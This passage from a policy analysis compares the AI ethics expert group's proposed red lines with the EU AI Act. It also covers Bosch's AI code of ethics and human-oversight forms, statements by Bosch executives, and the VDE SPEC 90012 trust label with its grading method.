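Some members came to think the Commission had paid the group little attention anyway. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that prepared the ground for the AI Act. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group and had left members to read about it in the press. The Commission had ignored, for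 instance, their proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". If the group mattered as little by then as they claimed, the industry members' influence over its texts also mattered less than the critics had feared.

### Which red lines became law

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, at least partly covers two of the four subjects that Klöver and Fanta report from the workshops.

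| Proposed red line | Draft Guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A concern; asks for transparency and ideally an opt-out | Prohibited if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Automated identification, for example by face recognition | A concern where neither existing law nor core values clearly justify it | Live identification in public places by police prohibited, with exceptions |
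| Covert AI | Developers should ensure that people know, or can find out, that they are dealing with a machine | Not prohibited as such; people must be able to tell, or the provider must ensure that they are informed |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern; supports Parliament's call for a binding position | Outside the Act, which exempts systems used solely for military purposes |

The ban on scoring in the final Act covers companies as well as public authorities. The group's draft had discussed scoring only by public authorities, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had the same limit.

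The Act's limits on face recognition are much weaker than a red line. Police may still use live identification to search for victims of abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The Act classifies identifying people afterwards from recorded footage as high-risk but generally allows it. In a letter to Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission (2021) wrote that data protection law already prohibited remote biometric identification in principle, and that the AI proposal would add to those rules without replacing them. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases.

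Metzinger had expected more on weapons. In the 2021 interview he complained that the proposed law dealt with the subject in a single sentence. He blamed the arms lobby but offered no evidence. He also acknowledged that some members of the expert group had wanted to leave the matter to national governments.

The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, was not among those four subjects, but it is the prohibition most likely to matter to an industrial employer. According to a recital, tiredness is a physical state and not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a factory camera that checks whether a forklift driver is too tired to work. It does cover software that judges workers' job satisfaction from their faces. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, so the later postponement of the high-risk duties left them in force.

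Much of the detail of those high-risk duties now depends on technical standards, and the European committee drafting them has drawn the same complaint about who holds the seats. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, writes that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from business.

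## What Peylo and Bosch made of the group's ideas

No public statement by Peylo about AI, in German or English, has turned up from his years on the expert group, 2018 to 2020. Bosch's *Artificial intelligence*, a press release for the company's first AI conference in 2018, lists him as a speaker but quotes only two other Bosch managers and an outside scientist. The foreword to the company's November 2020 brochure on German attitudes to AI is by Michael Bolle, its chief technology officer (Bosch, 2020). The earliest public record of Peylo's views is a short talk summary from October 2021. Bosch had set out its own position in an AI code of ethics in February 2020.

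### A company code with its own red lines

The code has five principles:

- Every Bosch AI product should reflect the company motto, "Invented for life", which combines innovation with social responsibility.
- AI should not make decisions about people without a human arbiter. It should serve people as a tool.
- AI products should be safe, robust and explainable.
- Trust is one of the company's basic values, and its AI products should be trustworthy.
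- Bosch observes the law when it develops AI products and takes its bearings from ethical principles.

The wording draws partly on the expert group's formula of lawful, ethical and robust AI. In an undated talk, published as a transcript by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, a Bosch speaker said the company had used the group's work as its outside framework to avoid duplicating existing work, then added its own values. The speaker also said that Peylo represented Bosch in the group, and the November 2020 brochure likewise describes the company as represented there. Both descriptions fit a company seat better than a personal one, though neither is a formal record.

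The five principles cover much less than the group's seven requirements and do not mention privacy, discrimination or redress. In a German summary of the code, Bosch (2020) added that no AI product or use of one should conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers privacy and discrimination. The declaration is a sensible reference for a company that sells worldwide, but it gives engineers little practical guidance.

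Bosch also announced that it had set "red lines", a term the expert group had removed from the Guidelines. The only red line in the German summary is that Bosch does not allow AI to weigh the lives of individuals or groups against each other.

This line has little in common with Metzinger and Bergmann's list, which dealt with weapons, scoring, face recognition and covert AI. Bosch's example concerns a choice that a self-driving car might face if it could not avoid hitting someone. German road traffic law has contained a narrower rule since 2021, under which an autonomous vehicle that can't avoid endangering a life may not rank people by personal characteristics. Bosch probably loses few sales by keeping to the line, which it set itself and can change.

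### Three forms of control and an emergency brake

Bosch took over the group's three terms for human oversight but changed what they mean.

| Form of control | The Guidelines | Bosch's code | Bosch's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | People oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide whether to use it at all | The system is purely an aid, and a person decides what to do with its results | Help with classifying objects or organisms |
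| Human-in-the-loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | The system decides, but a person can override it at any time | Parking assistance |
| Human-on-the-loop | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation | Engineers set the parameters beforehand and check the results afterwards | Emergency braking |

The first term changed most, and in Bosch's version it describes a way of working with a tool that someone has already decided to use. The Bosch speaker in KuppingerCole's transcript openly described this difference in outlook, saying that an academic asks whether a company should do something at all, while a business asks how to do it without exposing itself to ethical risks. The speaker wanted to combine the two, but the code's three forms of control address only the business's question.

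Bosch needed the third form for systems such as an emergency brake, which has only a fraction of a second to act and cannot wait for the driver's permission. Engineers decide in advance when it should brake. If it is too sensitive, the car may stop abruptly for a drifting plastic bag and be hit from behind, but if it is too cautious, it brakes late for a pedestrian. According to Bosch, the engineers later test whether the system stayed within its parameters and adjust them if necessary. The German summary also provides for a person who can review the decision on behalf of those it affected.

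This comes fairly close to the group's definition, except that the group wanted people to monitor the system in operation and Bosch describes a check in retrospect. It is harder to reconcile with the company's claim that people keep control of every decision its AI makes. In his foreword, Bolle supported that claim with a survey in which 85% of Germans agreed that people should always be able to correct an AI's decisions, but nobody can correct the decisions of an emergency brake. The Guidelines offer a better defence of such a system, because they allow for limited oversight and call for more testing in those cases.

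### From the code to a development milestone

The BCAI, which Peylo headed, led the working groups that turned the code into instructions. Their members came from departments such as security, automated driving, audit and quality management. According to KuppingerCole's transcript, the groups covered developing AI business, operating and maintaining Bosch's own AI products, using other companies' products, and working with systems that support decisions.

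The result was a set of questions for project leaders, many of whom wanted to comply but didn't know how. The first question is which of the three forms of control applies, since this indicates how critical the system is. The next are whom the system affects, which hardware, software and data it involves, whether it adapts, and who is responsible for it if it does. The speaker used a navigation system as an example. The driver is the obvious user, but the fastest route may run through a quiet residential area, where people in their gardens also have an interest in the system.

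In his 2021 talk, Peylo described the next stage, in which Bosch matches quality criteria to its existing development procedures, cross-references them with the code's guidelines, and checks them at fixed milestones. This is a practical design, because engineers have to pass those milestones anyway. But neither he nor the other speaker is on record as naming a product that Bosch stopped or changed because of the code. The speaker mentioned an interdisciplinary ethics commission, open to requests from any employee, only as something Bosch wanted in future.

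### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Peylo gave that talk on 13 October 2021 to 25 experts from business and academia at an online workshop of Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy. Forum Privatheit's summary, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz*, paraphrases him and once misprints his first name as "Christian". Some passages, such as the remark that AI calls into question how people see themselves, closely resemble the talk that KuppingerCole transcribed. So he was probably presenting the company's position, at least in part.

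His first point was that AI systems themselves should be trustworthy, not only the people who develop them. He meant that the systems' behaviour should be transparent and traceable so that people can interact with them.

Metzinger had rejected this way of speaking in April 2019, in the op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The two positions conflict, though there is no sign that Peylo had the op-ed in mind.

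Trusting a person usually means expecting them to have good intentions and keep their word. A brake has no intentions, so in this sense Metzinger is right, and "reliable" would be a better word. Peylo's point still holds with that word. Whether anyone can trace a system's decisions depends on the system itself. Honest, careful people can build a system whose decisions nobody can trace, and their good character does little to help a driver whose car brakes for no reason on a motorway.

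Metzinger's second argument is more damaging. He wrote that good, robust AI in the hands of an unethical company or government would only make its unethical behaviour more effective. Transparency and traceability do not prevent that, since software that picks out demonstrators' faces for the police could log and explain every match. Peylo's definition, as the organisers report it, omits a system's purpose, which the Guidelines cover by requiring AI to be ethical as well as robust.

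Participants at the workshop usefully suggested asking who trusts whom, in what respect, why and under what circumstances. A driver can rely on the brake to work in the rain, and trust Bosch to recall it if it doesn't. Peylo had said "not only" the developers, so he presumably wanted both.

### Learning systems and voluntary rules

Peylo also argued that existing product liability laws and safety rules were not made for systems that change as they learn. If a brake's software keeps learning after an authority approves it, the brake in a car that crashes a year later may behave differently from the one that passed the test. Peylo said companies had to ask how they could guarantee safety standards for such systems, but the summary records no answer from him. The expert group had recommended a review of liability law in 2019, and in 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which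 requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

His most contestable remark was a prediction that voluntary rules and ethical standards could reduce the need for certification by state authorities. The remark resembles what critics of ethics washing had warned about but is narrower, because certification is only one way to enforce a law and nothing in the summary shows him opposing the law itself. The Commission's AI Act proposal, then six months old, also relied largely on self-assessment, though against legal requirements.

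Two other speakers at the workshop gave reasons to doubt the prediction. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, pointed out that companies face no consequences for departing from ethics guidelines, and that some advertise principles they ignored in development. Lajla Fetic of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, had helped write the Algo.Rules, a set of rules for designing algorithmic systems. She said the rules had attracted wide public interest in 2019, but companies had not adopted them universally.

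Fetic's experience is stronger evidence, because it concerns rules that were well known and came with a practical guide. A voluntary code can replace an outside check only if someone would notice a breach and the company would suffer consequences. Bosch checks its own code, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does so strictly.

### A label for digital trust

A year later, Peylo, then leading Bosch's Digital Trust project, gave law a larger role. In *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance*, a set of slides dated 31 October, Peylo (2022) started from the poor security of connected devices. He wrote that trust in them was broken and that legislators had begun to enforce higher standards. The slides carry the name of a quality conference held by VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, and also appeared at a car industry event in Baden-Württemberg.

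According to one slide, the Commission "adopts" the expert group's view of trustworthy AI in its proposal for the AI Act. This is broadly right for the technical requirements, but the Act left much of the ethical part voluntary. On another slide, Peylo called legislation and standardisation "formal ways to express expectations of society". That is easier to accept for laws, which elected politicians pass, than for AI standards, which come from a committee drawn mostly from business.

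Peylo proposed a label that customers could use to decide how much digital trust they needed. Once the label was complete and the EU had accepted it, he wrote, it could also show them in a simple way whether a product complied with the law. Bosch and Siemens had worked with VDE and other companies on a specification for the label, VDE SPEC 90012, which VDE published in April 2022. VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* also names SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV SÜD as partners.

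The specification covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. An earlier list also included environmental sustainability, which the specification leaves out. That list was drawn from a comparison of 21 sets of AI principles, including the expert group's.

### Transparency, from value to grade

The label is based on a method called VCIO (Value, Criterion, Indicator, Observable). It breaks a value into criteria and sets questions, called indicators, for each criterion. Each question is answered with something an assessor can observe. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) uses transparency as an example. Hallensleben was head of digitalisation and AI at VDE and chaired the European committee for AI standards.

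One criterion for transparency is that the company discloses where its data comes from. The first indicator asks whether it has documented the origin of the data. There are three possible observations:

- the company comprehensively logs all training and operating data and keeps track of versions;
- an intermediary, such as the data supplier, does this for it;
- nobody keeps a log.

A product that fails this indicator can't reach the better grades (D and above in Hallensleben's example), however well it does on the others. Two further indicators count towards the score. One measures whether people can understand which data the system uses in each individual case, and the other whether the company has fully described its training data. The assessor averages the scores to set the grade.

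Suppose the supplier of the camera on the production line applies for the label. It has logged every training picture, so it meets the entry requirement. It can explain in general terms which data the model uses, but not for a particular rejected part, and its description of the training data has gaps. These two middling answers might earn it a C for transparency (the answers and the grade are invented). A full assessment would also cover a second criterion, accessibility, by checking whether the supplier had tested its explanations on the people who need them, such as the workers on the line.

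This is an advance on ALTAI's private self-rating, because whether a log exists is a matter of fact and an outsider could ask to see it. Since the scores are averaged, a good answer can hide a poor one unless the poor one is at a gate. The label limits this problem by grading each value separately, so a product might have an A for privacy and a D for transparency.

The method is designed to avoid fixed moral rules, such as a rule that a child matters more than an old person. Bosch's one published red line would forbid such a rule. The specification also doesn't state which grade is good enough. Hallensleben called that a political decision, which each jurisdiction makes differently. Peylo hoped the label would show legal compliance, but without a pass mark, a customer can't tell from a C for transparency whether the product is legal.

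Under the plan that Hallensleben presented in July 2023, a company could earn the label by evaluating its product in-house and declaring its own compliance, or by paying an approved institution to audit the product and issue a certificate. The AI Trust Alliance, which was to license the label, was still being set up. VDE now offers the specification for free and sells independent audits under a separate seal, AIQ, but does not present the label as accepted EU proof of compliance.

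### Hartung's attack on regulation

Bosch's chief executive at the time, Stefan Hartung, criticized EU rules much more harshly in June 2025. "Europe is unnecessarily delaying its AI future with excessive regulation", he said at a company technology event. According to RTÉ's *Bosch CEO warns Europe against over-regulating AI*, he warned that "we will regulate ourselves to death" unless lawmakers limited themselves to a framework for the most important points.

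The full speech is milder than the headlines. In the text published in Hartung and Rueckert's *AI that gets things moving* (2025), Hartung called the EU's plan for uniform rules on trustworthy AI "fundamentally correct", because AI should serve people and customers will pay only for AI they trust. But he objected to how the EU was carrying it out. He said the clear standards companies needed were late, and the duty to test, monitor and document systems continuously added bureaucracy.

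He was right about the standards, and their lateness later helped delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU AI Act betrifft weit mehr deutsche Unternehmen als angenommen* (Elektronikpraxis, July 2026) still listed missing standards among the causes of uncertainty for German companies. His example of automated driving was weaker, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to the EU's separate approval rules, so its high-risk duties do not apply directly to self-driving cars.

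The complaint about monitoring and documentation is also hard to reconcile with Bosch's own code, under which engineers check afterwards whether an emergency brake behaved as intended, since they need records to do that. Perhaps Hartung objected more to the form and quantity of the paperwork than to the idea, but he didn't make that distinction.

Bosch's formal lobbying position was closer to the expert group's. In June 2024 the company stated in the German parliament's lobby register that it wanted EU regulation of AI to build trust and match its requirements to each system's risk (Lobbyregister, *Forderung einer vertrauensfördernden EU Regulierung von KI (AI-Act)*, 2024). The entry was still current on 30 June 2026, the day Hartung stepped down as Bosch's CEO (Leggett, *Bosch CEO steps down*, 2026).

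Peylo took part in a panel on implementing the AI Act at a Bitkom conference on 25 September 2024, alongside speakers from Allianz, TÜV AI.Lab and Boston Consulting Group. Bitkom's *Implementing the AI Act* (2024) lists the speakers but not what they said. There is no known later statement by Peylo on the Act, and no public source shows whether he agrees with Hartung.
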